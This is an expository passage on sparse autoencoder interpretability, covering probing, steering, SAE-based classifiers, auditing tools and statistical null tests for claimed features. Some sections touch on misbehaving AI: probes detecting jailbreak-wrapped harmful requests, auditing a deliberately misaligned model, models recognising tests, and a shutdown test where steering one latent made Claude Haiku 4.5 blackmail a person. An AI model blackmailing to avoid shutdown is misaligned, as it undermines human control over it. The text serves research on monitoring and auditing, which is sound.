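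The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues removed all the month-to-month entries from the matrix, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still showed the months in order. The order then comes from other words whose use varies with the season, such as "ski", which occurs more often with "December" than with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but using the numbers from one to seventeen did not restore it.

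### Predictions that arithmetic does not make

Circles for days and months appear in GPT-2 and in plain word embeddings, neither of which can do modular arithmetic. The account based on word counts predicts these circles, but a need to do modular arithmetic cannot explain them. The word-count account also predicts the circles' relative sizes from the text. Modular arithmetic could well use several frequencies at once, but it gives no reason to expect the circles' sizes to follow word counts.

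Years are a good test because, unlike days and months, they don't repeat. Karkada and colleagues predict that years form an open curve, made of waves that do not complete a whole number of cycles, and they found one in both word embeddings and language models. Such a curve explains the apparent circle of years in GPT-2 more easily than sums that wrap around after a century. The fit may not be exact, because *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 seems to place recent years further apart than earlier ones. An association that depends only on the interval between years would not produce that uneven spacing.

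Word counts cannot explain every circle. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition with data in which each pair of numbers occurred only once, so no numbers were correlated, and the network still learned circles. Accuracy was 94% when they kept only the circles' directions and 3% when they removed them. In that network, the task must have created the circles. Month names, however, do occur together in the predicted pattern, so their circle alone is not evidence that arithmetic shaped it.

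### A by-product that the model can use

How a circle arises does not determine how a model uses it. Word statistics can arrange the months in a ring, and later layers can then learn to read the month from that ring. Karkada and colleagues expect models to use the geometry that their theory derives.

Surrogate embeddings that kept the associations between months would show the same circle, so a real circle would fail a test against them. Even then, the edits to Mistral and Llama would be just as effective. Similarly, the single axis of the linearly tuned neurons could not pass a test against a matched null, but it still encoded the strength of the stimulus.

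Evidence that arithmetic shaped the circle would have to show that the circle differs from what word counts alone would produce. If training on sums had changed the spacing of the months or the relative sizes of the circles, comparing the model's circles with embeddings from the same text could reveal it.

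## Whether features predict or change what a model does

A language model can contain a pattern without using it as we would expect. GPT-2, for example, represents the months in a circle but cannot do arithmetic with them. A latent can also be easy to explain, and recur with every random seed, without affecting what the model writes. To find out whether a latent predicts or changes what the model does, researchers probe it, ablate it or steer with it.

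With a probe, they predict a property of a text, such as whether it is about baseball, from the activity of one or more latents. If the probe works, the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it. Ablation sets a latent to zero while the model runs, and steering sets it to a chosen value, usually a high one. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a common procedure for steering. They run the SAE, change latent $f$ from its value $z_f$ to $\alpha$, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the edited latent cancels out, which leaves

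$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - z_f)\,\mathbf{d}_f$$

where $\mathbf{d}_f$ is the latent's decoder direction. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ablation. The edit is just a push along one direction, so researchers can compare it with a push of the same size along any other direction.

If ablating a latent changes the model's answer, the answer depended on that direction. If the answer stays the same, the model may still use the latent, because another latent may carry the same information. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, but they might also respond to a direction that is never active in ordinary text.

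### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction and control on the same concepts. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the written explanations of Gemma Scope latents. Each concept had 144 training passages, half of which contained it. The test passages included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

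To test steering, the researchers pushed the models' activations towards a concept while the models answered ten general instructions. A language model judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets zero.

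The detection score below is the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between the two classes' average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its written explanation | 0.695 | 0.165 |
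| SAE latent chosen with the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The SAEs often had a latent that followed the concept well, but a different latent had the explanation that named the concept. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the explanations. However, choosing a latent that detects the concept better did not improve steering. The classifier based on word counts has no access to Gemma's activations, yet it detected concepts almost as well as the best methods, so high detection scores on these passages are weak evidence about what is inside the model.

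The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose that a concept has strength $s$, an unrelated signal has strength $n$, and the activation is $(s+n,\ n)$. The best probe has direction $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second number from the first leaves exactly $s$. But adding $(1,-1)$ to the activation raises $s$ by 2 and also lowers $n$ by 1. The difference between average activations points along $(1,0)$, and adding that direction changes only $s$. For a similar reason, Jørgensen and Hansen use a latent's decoder direction, rather than its encoder direction, as the feature.

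Jørgensen and Hansen also dispute the low steering score. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites' topics, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though less well than prompting. The comparison favours the SAEs, because the LoRA scores come from the original 500 concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the topics that the SAE represents best. The new topics also seem easier, since prompting scored higher on them too.

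When choosing latents, they checked whether each one affected the model's output. Their most useful result is that leaving out this check made little difference. Among the selected latents, those that closely followed a topic usually also pushed the model towards it.

### Classifying text with latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers perform better when trained on SAE latents than on raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or athletes who play basketball, and used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on the raw activations. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

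With so many methods and SAEs, an SAE will sometimes get the best test score by luck. To avoid this, the researchers used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and then compared the test scores. An SAE probe was the best option on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unbalanced classes. When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.

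Researchers had expected SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar text, since a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer accidental patterns. One latent almost perfectly identified English sentences containing "living room", with a score of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase. The latent's explanation, "mentions of living rooms", would not have revealed this failure.

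The choice of baseline also affected the result. At first, the SAE probes used only a text's last token and beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's highest activity over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines were still limited to the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

### Detecting harmful requests

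Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test in 2025, in which probes had to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful, including when the user added a jailbreak (text designed to get around the model's refusal). They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other data sets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

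A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. Single SAE latents could not fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fit it but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Additional SAE training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The SAE's reconstruction causes some of the loss. A linear probe that used reconstructions instead of the original activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones. An SAE can therefore discard information that matters only when the text changes.

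These results led to a dispute about what the test measures. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers. For example, harmful intent could depend on many concepts, and a probe limited to a few latents would miss some of them. A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the study with 113 tasks, made a similar point and added that some properties may be clearer in a layer other than the one tested. The study's researchers agreed that testing several layers would be fairer but doubted that it would make a big difference.

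The DeepMind team replied that a large gap still counts against SAEs, either because they missed the concept or because the concepts they find are not the ones people need. This is a good argument about how useful SAEs are for detecting things people can already label. But it does not settle whether a model uses the SAE latents, because a classifier that reads activations does not change what the model does.

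### Problems that latents helped to find

Latents have been more helpful when researchers did not know what to look for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have done well by checking the punctuation. The researchers corrected the data before training their probes, so the linear probe's excellent results partly depend on this SAE finding.

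Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar data set. They then had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from 25% of the labels. Using another latent, they found that computer-written texts in a different data set were more likely to end in a full stop. In both cases, they later used an ordinary classifier to find the same problem. They still considered latents more convenient, and thought the classifier method might fail if the accidental pattern was only the second or third most important.

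Simpler methods have also worked well on some tasks where SAEs were used. Marks recalls that when auditors investigated a deliberately misaligned model in a 2025 exercise, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. He and his colleagues had also used SAE latents to remove gender information from a classifier that guessed people's professions, without needing examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved effective too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, but he still thinks using latents could help when no simple list of words captures the unwanted information.

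Auditing agents can also use latents. In *AuditBench* (2026), one tool runs Llama 3.3 70B on 50 prompts and takes the 50 most active latents at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removes latents about syntax and discards tokens whose latents do not form a coherent group, so the agent sees only the latents that Haiku keeps.

### Two latents for green

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) shows how an intervention can correct an explanation. Its example uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces what a model's layers compute. When someone asks the model what colour grass is, two of the transcoder's latents activate on the same token. Both respond to text about green and promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect.

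The researchers then looked at how each latent affects later latents. The ineffective latent was connected to latents for colour codes, so they asked the model for the hexadecimal code of green. Suppressing the latent now changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. This is good evidence for their revised explanation, because they had predicted which question the latent would affect.

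The researchers applied the same method to a test in which a model discovers that it will be shut down and has an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Several latents seemed to be about desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on that desperation. Increasing this latent's activity made the model blackmail the person, while increasing the others' activity had no effect. The experiment shows that increasing the latent's activity can cause blackmail, but not that the latent caused any blackmail that occurred without this intervention.

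### Reading activations as text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the trained systems explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

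Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers. Anyone with access to the data can check this finding, so it does not depend on the descriptions being accurate.

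Individual descriptions are less reliable and sometimes contain false details about the text. The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model wrote. When the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", they changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. This worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

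### What laboratories were using in late 2026

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term effort to break models down into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on monitoring models' activations and investigating misbehaviour, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The company had not given up on SAEs, and the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new "turn-averaged" version. The October issue presents an improved Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there.

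Google DeepMind's team made basic SAE research a lower priority after the results on harmful requests and other disappointing comparisons, but kept SAEs as one of its tools. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider move from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on models that recognise when they are being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

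Other researchers returned to the model's own neurons, which do not require a separately trained dictionary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped auditors find hidden behaviours. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that this work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks in 2026 with Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata works.

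### Damage and dormant pathways

Steering can change a model's answer simply by damaging the model. In *AxBench*, stronger steering always made the answers follow the instructions less well, whichever method supplied the direction. In the earlier layers, very strong steering also made the target concept appear less. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage". The risk of damage is greatest when steering takes a latent far beyond the values it reaches on ordinary text, because later layers have never processed such activations.

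An edit can also mislead without being large. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit can make a model behave as if a feature had changed by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose that an activation has three coordinates, and that a feature $s$ is either 1 or −1:

$$\mathbf{x} = (s,\ 0,\ s), \qquad \text{output} = 2x_2 + x_3$$

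The first coordinate follows the feature, but the output ignores it. The second affects the output, but it is always zero on normal inputs. The model really uses the third. Now suppose a researcher chooses the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and, on an input with $s=1$, replaces the activation's component along $\mathbf{v}$ with its value from an input with $s=-1$. The activation changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(0,-1,1)$, and the output changes from 1 to

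$$2\times(-1) + 1 = -1$$

which is exactly the output for the other input. The researcher would conclude that the model stores the feature along $\mathbf{v}$, although the edit never touched the coordinate that the model uses. Ablation would be misleading too, since setting the component along $\mathbf{v}$ to zero changes the output from 1 to 0.

Copying the first two coordinates separately exposes the error. The output does not depend on the first, and the second is zero for both inputs, so neither change has any effect. The edited activation, $(0,-1,1)$, also never occurs on a normal input, which is another warning sign. Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers need more evidence before they claim to have found where a model stores a feature, not that such edits are useless.

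### Controls for an intervention

A common control is to push the model by the same amount in a random direction. If the effect comes from damage alone, the random push should often produce it too. But this null is easy to beat, because a random direction in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction that the model uses. The causal editing tests with frozen SAEs make a related comparison with random decoder directions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges et al., 2026) also includes random directions.

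A better control for testing a latent's meaning is another latent that responds to similar text and promotes similar words. The two latents for green were alike in both ways, so those similarities cannot explain why only one of them changed the answer about grass. A researcher can also compare latents that are active equally often, or change the same latent's activation in a context where its explanation predicts no effect.

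Experiments on whole circuits, which are groups of latents that together are supposed to produce a behaviour, also need a matched control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses SAEs at 26 layers of a model, with 425,984 latents in total. For each example, it compares a normal input with an altered one. Only the latents that differ between the two, about 10,700 to 31,100, can receive a score for their effect on the answer. If the control were drawn from all the latents, typically 93 to 97% of it would be latents that had not changed, and almost any circuit would look important by comparison. The paper therefore draws its control from latents that received a score on at least one training example.

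Comparisons with prompting and linear probes show whether SAEs are the best tool for a job. They are not controls of this kind, because a latent can perform worse than a prompt and still be part of the model's computation.

### What complete access does not solve

To rule out that a rotation in motor cortex comes from elsewhere, researchers would need to record every neuron and every input, including those from the thalamus. The equivalent is possible in a language model, because the activations for all tokens at one layer of the residual stream determine everything in later layers. A researcher can also change one direction, hold everything else at that layer fixed, and repeat the experiment on the same input as often as necessary. But in the brain-computer interface experiment, researchers could only reward monkeys for changing their own activity, and could not tell which part of the brain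 prevented a change.

But researchers still have to choose what to edit. A computer could test 425,984 latents one at a time on a given prompt, but this can miss information that two latents share, and there are about 91 billion pairs. The relevant direction may also not correspond to any latent. The dormant pathway in the example above would mislead even a researcher who had recorded every coordinate perfectly.

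Explanations are a poor guide to which latent will change a model's answer. In the May *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 means it always ranked the right latent first and guessing gives 0.5 on average, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each latent most. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each latent promotes and its connections to later latents.

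## How to build a null test for sparse autoencoder features

Suppose researchers train an SAE with 16,384 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sort the latents into 1,000 groups with similar decoder directions, reconstruct the activations from each group alone and plot the results, much as Engels and colleagues did to find the weekday circle. The points in one plot form a ring. The researchers want to claim that this group of latents forms a structure the model learned. Most of the controls they need to test this claim are in the earlier sections.

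### Fixing the claim and the score

The claim has two parts, which need different surrogates. The first is that the points form a rounder ring than simpler properties of the activations would produce. The second is that training produced the ring. The researchers should write down in advance what result would count against each part. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features, notes that most papers do not state such conditions.

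They also need a score. For each group, they can project the rebuilt activations onto the first two principal components, measure each point's distance $r$ from the centre, and calculate

$$T = \Big(1-\frac{\text{sd}(r)}{\text{mean}(r)}\Big)\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the variances along the two components. A perfect ring scores 1. A round Gaussian cloud scores about 0.48, because the standard deviation of $r$ is then 0.52 times its mean.

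The ratio of variances rules out two tight clusters on opposite sides of the centre. These have a constant $r$, so the first factor alone would give them a perfect score, but the ratio lowers it to 0. Three equal clusters in a triangle still score 1, so researchers who want a fuller ring have to add a condition, such as a limit on the gaps between neighbouring points.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example of a trivial candidate scoring well. Physicists often judge a simplified description of a system by whether its variables predict their own future values. A description that maps every state to zero predicts them perfectly but keeps no information about the system. It passed such a test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

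Explained variance is a poor score for a related reason. When most of the variance lies along one direction, an SAE can score well by reproducing that direction alone. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a vision model in which 96% of the variance lay along one principal component. An SAE left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but it left 34% of the variance outside that component unexplained.

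The surrogates can account for a search through 1,000 groups, but not for a score that the researchers designed after seeing the ring. The researchers should therefore apply the score to new text and to an SAE trained with a different random seed.

### Which simpler properties to preserve

For activations, the obvious properties to preserve are the mean, the covariance and the token frequencies. Token frequencies matter because a very common word can form a tight cluster of its own.

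Correlation between neighbouring tokens is easier to overlook. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) measured it in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B by reconstructing each token's activation as a weighted sum of the activations before it. With a context of 500 tokens, this explained up to 80% of the variance. Part of this is automatic, because 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would capture about 22%, and 500 activations from unrelated texts would probably capture more.

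Lubana and colleagues' other measurements do not have this problem. An activation's similarity to those 5 to 20 tokens earlier depended on its position in the text, and the effective number of dimensions rose steadily through the text. When they shuffled the positions within each text, the number of dimensions stayed nearly constant. Activations are therefore non-stationary, meaning their statistics change along the text. Shuffling tokens destroys this trend and the correlation between neighbouring activations, along with any structure the researchers wanted to test.

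A short calculation shows how misleading such a shuffle can be. Suppose that a latent's activity is unrelated to a label, such as whether a passage is about law. Both tend to stay the same for a while, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring tokens that fades geometrically with distance. Over $n$ tokens, the variance of the sample correlation between the two is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+0.8^2}{1-0.8^2} \approx \frac{4.6}{n}$$

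After a shuffle, the variance of the correlation is only $1/n$. The real correlation varies by chance 2.1 times as widely as the shuffled ones, so a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false positive 36% of the time. More text does not help, because both variances shrink at the same rate. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) calls such error rates "shockingly different" from the intended ones.

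Researchers can avoid the problem by shifting the latent's activity along the text by a random number of tokens. This keeps the correlation between neighbouring tokens, as the time shifts did in the test on mouse frontal cortex. However, *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) requires one of the series to be stationary, which is doubtful for activations. If the texts have equal length, it is safer to pair one text's activity with another's labels, position by position, because this also keeps any trend along the text.

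A null test should also account for known groups in the data. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) compared several measures of 21 models' internal representations with how well the models transfer between languages. One measure correlated with transfer at 0.84. Shuffling the models freely gave p = 0.0001, but shuffling them only within families of related models gave p = 0.405, so differences between families could explain the association. The within-family shuffle is also less sensitive because each family has few members, but another measure still passed it (p = 0.014).

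### Choosing the surrogates

The main candidates differ in what they keep, and so in which claim they can test.

| Surrogate | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with its tokens in random order | Trained model, token frequencies | Grammar and meaning across words | The structure depends on context |
| Finished activations in random order | Every activation, mean, covariance | Correlation between neighbours, trend along the text | A pattern over time exceeds chance |
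| Gaussian activations with matched covariance | Mean, covariance | Clusters, sparse features, token identity | The structure exceeds what the covariance predicts |
| Model with randomised weights | Text, architecture, scale of the weights if matched | Arrangement of the learned weights | Training produced the structure |
| SAE with frozen random parts | Trained model, text | Learning in the frozen part | A score depends on what that part learned |
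| Random directions | Size of an edit | Relation between the edit and the model | An effect exceeds that of any equal push |

Shuffling the words before running the model is easy to confuse with shuffling the activations afterward. Shuffling the words changes the activations themselves. If researchers only reorder the activations, an SAE trained on them learns the same latents, apart from training noise, because its loss is a sum of separate terms for each token. The ring would be just as round, so this shuffle cannot test it. Lubana and colleagues show that the usual SAE loss in effect assumes that tokens are independent of one another.

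A random rotation of all the activations has a similar limitation because it preserves every distance and angle, which leaves the ring as round as before. It can still test whether later layers depend on the structure's original position.

For the first part of the claim, Gaussian activations are a reasonable choice and the closest counterpart of tensor maximum entropy. If $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the mean of the real activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance, each surrogate activation is

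$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \boldsymbol\mu + L\boldsymbol\varepsilon, \qquad LL^{T}=\Sigma$$

where $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers. For a claim about order along the text, the researchers can also make neighbouring tokens similar:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t-\boldsymbol\mu = \rho\,(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_{t-1}-\boldsymbol\mu)+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,L\boldsymbol\varepsilon_t$$

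This keeps the covariance at $\Sigma$ and gives tokens $k$ places apart a correlation of $\rho^k$. It does not reproduce the changes along the text that Lubana and colleagues found. To reproduce them, $\rho$ and $\Sigma$ would have to vary with position.

Matching the covariance has already changed the interpretation of one result. Replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions far more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction, which looked like a strange defect of SAEs. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead took the directions from pairs of Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. In the layer they studied most, the reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as moving the activations in these directions did, although the match varied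 between layers.

Lee and Heimersheim caution that real activations are probably more clustered than Gaussian ones, so beating a Gaussian null could mean only that the activations form clusters. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports that a simple substitute, sums of random vectors, gave quite different results from a more realistic simulation. Earlier work had found it necessary to match both the sparsity of the latents and their similarity to each other.

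To test the second part of the claim, the researchers need models with random weights. They can keep the learned embeddings to test whether the trained layers improve the ring, or randomise the embeddings as well to test whether any part of the model learned the ring.

The size of the difference between a trained network and its random copies is as important to report as the p-value. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's activations. The probe reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45 on the embeddings alone, and still reached about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 times the spread among the random copies. The trained layers clearly added something, but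 much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

The last two rows of the table suit claims about scores and steering. But random directions are not a neutral baseline for steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that a large push in a random direction reduced a model's normal variety of words by about a third.

### Repeating the whole analysis

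For each surrogate, the researchers train a new SAE with the same size, sparsity and amount of data, sort its latents into 1,000 groups and score every group. Running the original SAE on the surrogate activations would be unfair, because it was trained on the real activations and would fit those better even if they contained no ring.

Repeating the analysis on surrogate data has to include selecting the striking examples. If the researchers keep the highest-scoring group in the real data, they also keep the highest-scoring group in each surrogate. For example, if the real ring scores 0.86 and the best groups from 20 Gaussian surrogates score between 0.55 and 0.71, then $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$.

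When people pick examples by eye, they can hide the real plot among surrogate plots. Someone who has not seen the data chooses the most striking plot from each of 20 datasets, 19 surrogate and one real, without knowing which is real. A second person then tries to identify the real plot, which they would do 5% of the time by chance.

### Testing 16,384 latents at once

Many claims concern a single latent, for example that it responds to legal text. To test this, researchers can keep one SAE and break the match between latents and labels in each surrogate. With 200 surrogates, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201. If none of the 16,384 latents has any relation to the label, the expected number that reach this value is

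$$16{,}384 \times \frac{1}{201} \approx 82$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/16{,}384$, or about 0.000003. To reach a p-value that small, the researchers would need 327,679 surrogates. That may be feasible if each surrogate only shuffles labels. If each one required an hour of SAE training, generating them all would take 37 years on one machine.

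Brain imaging researchers, who test many thousands of locations at once, solve this by recording only the largest score from each surrogate. At least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest score passes the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, so controlling the largest score controls the whole set. The corrected p-value for latent $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{1+\#\{b:\max_j T_{b,j}\ge T_i\}}{B+1}$$

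where $T_{b,j}$ is the score of latent $j$ in surrogate $b$. With 200 surrogates, a latent is significant at 0.05 if at most nine of them contain any latent that scores as high. Twenty surrogates are enough if the latent beats them all.

This method also works when each surrogate has its own SAE. Latent 5,000 in a retrained SAE does not correspond to latent 5,000 in the original, so researchers cannot calculate a separate p-value for each latent by comparing latents with the same index, but they can still compare the best latents from each SAE.

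Testing the largest score among many latents is less sensitive than testing a single latent. Suppose that the scores of irrelevant latents are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and that a relevant latent scores 3 on average. A test of that latent alone has a threshold of 1.64 and detects it 91% of the time. A test of the largest of 16,384 scores has a threshold of about 4.5 and detects the latent only 6% of the time.

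In this example, the Bonferroni correction is about as strict as a threshold based on the largest score. When latents overlap, the largest-score threshold is less strict than Bonferroni, which is why *PERMUTOOLS*, a description of software for such tests, says this method misses fewer real effects than conventional corrections. If the 16,384 latents behaved like 1,000 independent ones, the threshold would fall to 3.9 and the detection rate would rise to 19%. Researchers can also raise the detection rate by naming a few candidate latents before looking at the test data.

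Rarely active latents can distort the comparison because they can score well by chance. Suppose the label covers 10% of tokens and a latent's score is the share of its activity that falls on those tokens. A latent active on only four unrelated tokens has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a perfect score. With 16,384 such latents, one or two would score perfectly in a typical surrogate, and even an excellent common latent could not score higher. The researchers should exclude latents with too little activity, or divide each latent's score by the spread of its scores across the surrogates.

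Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the largest score in their search for latents that are more active when small models answer questions like "what fascinates you?" than when they explain recipes or car repairs. The largest difference in average activity was 31.55, while the largest difference in each shuffle averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles (p < 0.005).

They shuffled individual answers, although up to 100 answers came from the same prompt and probably resembled each other. Shuffling whole prompts would have produced larger differences by chance. The gap is so wide that the conclusion would almost certainly still hold, but that conclusion is modest, since we would expect some latent to distinguish philosophy from tomato soup.

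### Accepting a share of false discoveries

A researcher who wants a list of promising latents may not mind a few mistakes. It then makes more sense to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected latents. Enkhbayar (2025) did this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* for Pythia 70M latents related to the sentiment of film reviews.

The method gives every latent a "knockoff", an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other latents but no relation to the labels. A classifier receives both, and the method selects the latents that get clearly more weight than their copies. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, it selected 129 of 512 latents, and we would expect about 13 of those selections to be false.

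This guarantee depends on the quality of the copies. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian model, but an SAE latent is zero on most tokens, so a Gaussian copy is easy to tell apart from it. The method also needed more data points than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents and could not find rare ones. A test can miss real effects, so Enkhbayar is not justified in describing the 383 unselected latents as noise or spurious correlations.

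### Checking that the test can succeed

Researchers also need positive controls, cases where the structure is known to exist, because a test that never detects anything would also never produce a false positive. For the ring, they can add rings of different sizes to Gaussian surrogates and find the smallest one that the test reliably detects. If the test misses even large rings, a high p-value on the real data is not evidence that the ring is absent.

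Synthetic benchmarks provide more realistic test data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from known features that can be correlated or arranged in hierarchies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it to test metrics on a perfect SAE, which has the true feature directions, and three deliberately damaged ones: two with random weights and one with its decoder directions in the wrong order. A useful metric should score the perfect SAE well above the damaged ones.

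Even a test that rejects every null may not support the researchers' interpretation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* trained SAEs on four layers in two Pythia models and matched each latent with the next token that occurred unusually often when the latent was active. A latent passed if that token was more than four times as frequent as normal. None of the 16 null latents, which included random directions and latents with scrambled coordinates, passed.

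The researchers then checked whether removing each of the most strongly associated latents harmed predictions of its token more than other predictions. They used separate text for training the SAEs, matching latents with tokens and testing the effects. Removal supported the match for 45% of 405 latents, compared with 0.5% of control latents that were about equally active but matched with other tokens. The association was therefore informative, but this test did not confirm it for more than half of the latents.

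The other latents may still be relevant. The positive controls were directions that should strongly affect a given token. The test detected 90% of them in the smaller model, but in the larger model they often had the wrong effect, so a latent's failure there is hard to interpret. Activating latents where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the matches. The corresponding step for the ring would be to move activations around it and check whether the model's answers change as predicted.

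### Interpretability as statistical inference

Méloux and colleagues argue that the field should treat all its explanations as statistical estimates. Before testing an explanation, researchers would state which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They would then report the best explanation's error, how much that explanation varies with the random seed and the data, which nulls it beats, and whether other explanations fit equally well.

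A null test cannot provide the last item. Two SAEs with different latents can both beat every surrogate, and adding surrogates will not show which describes the model better. Méloux and colleagues consider this the deeper problem and recommend reporting the whole set of equally good explanations. For SAEs, that would mean at least reporting which latents recur across seeds.

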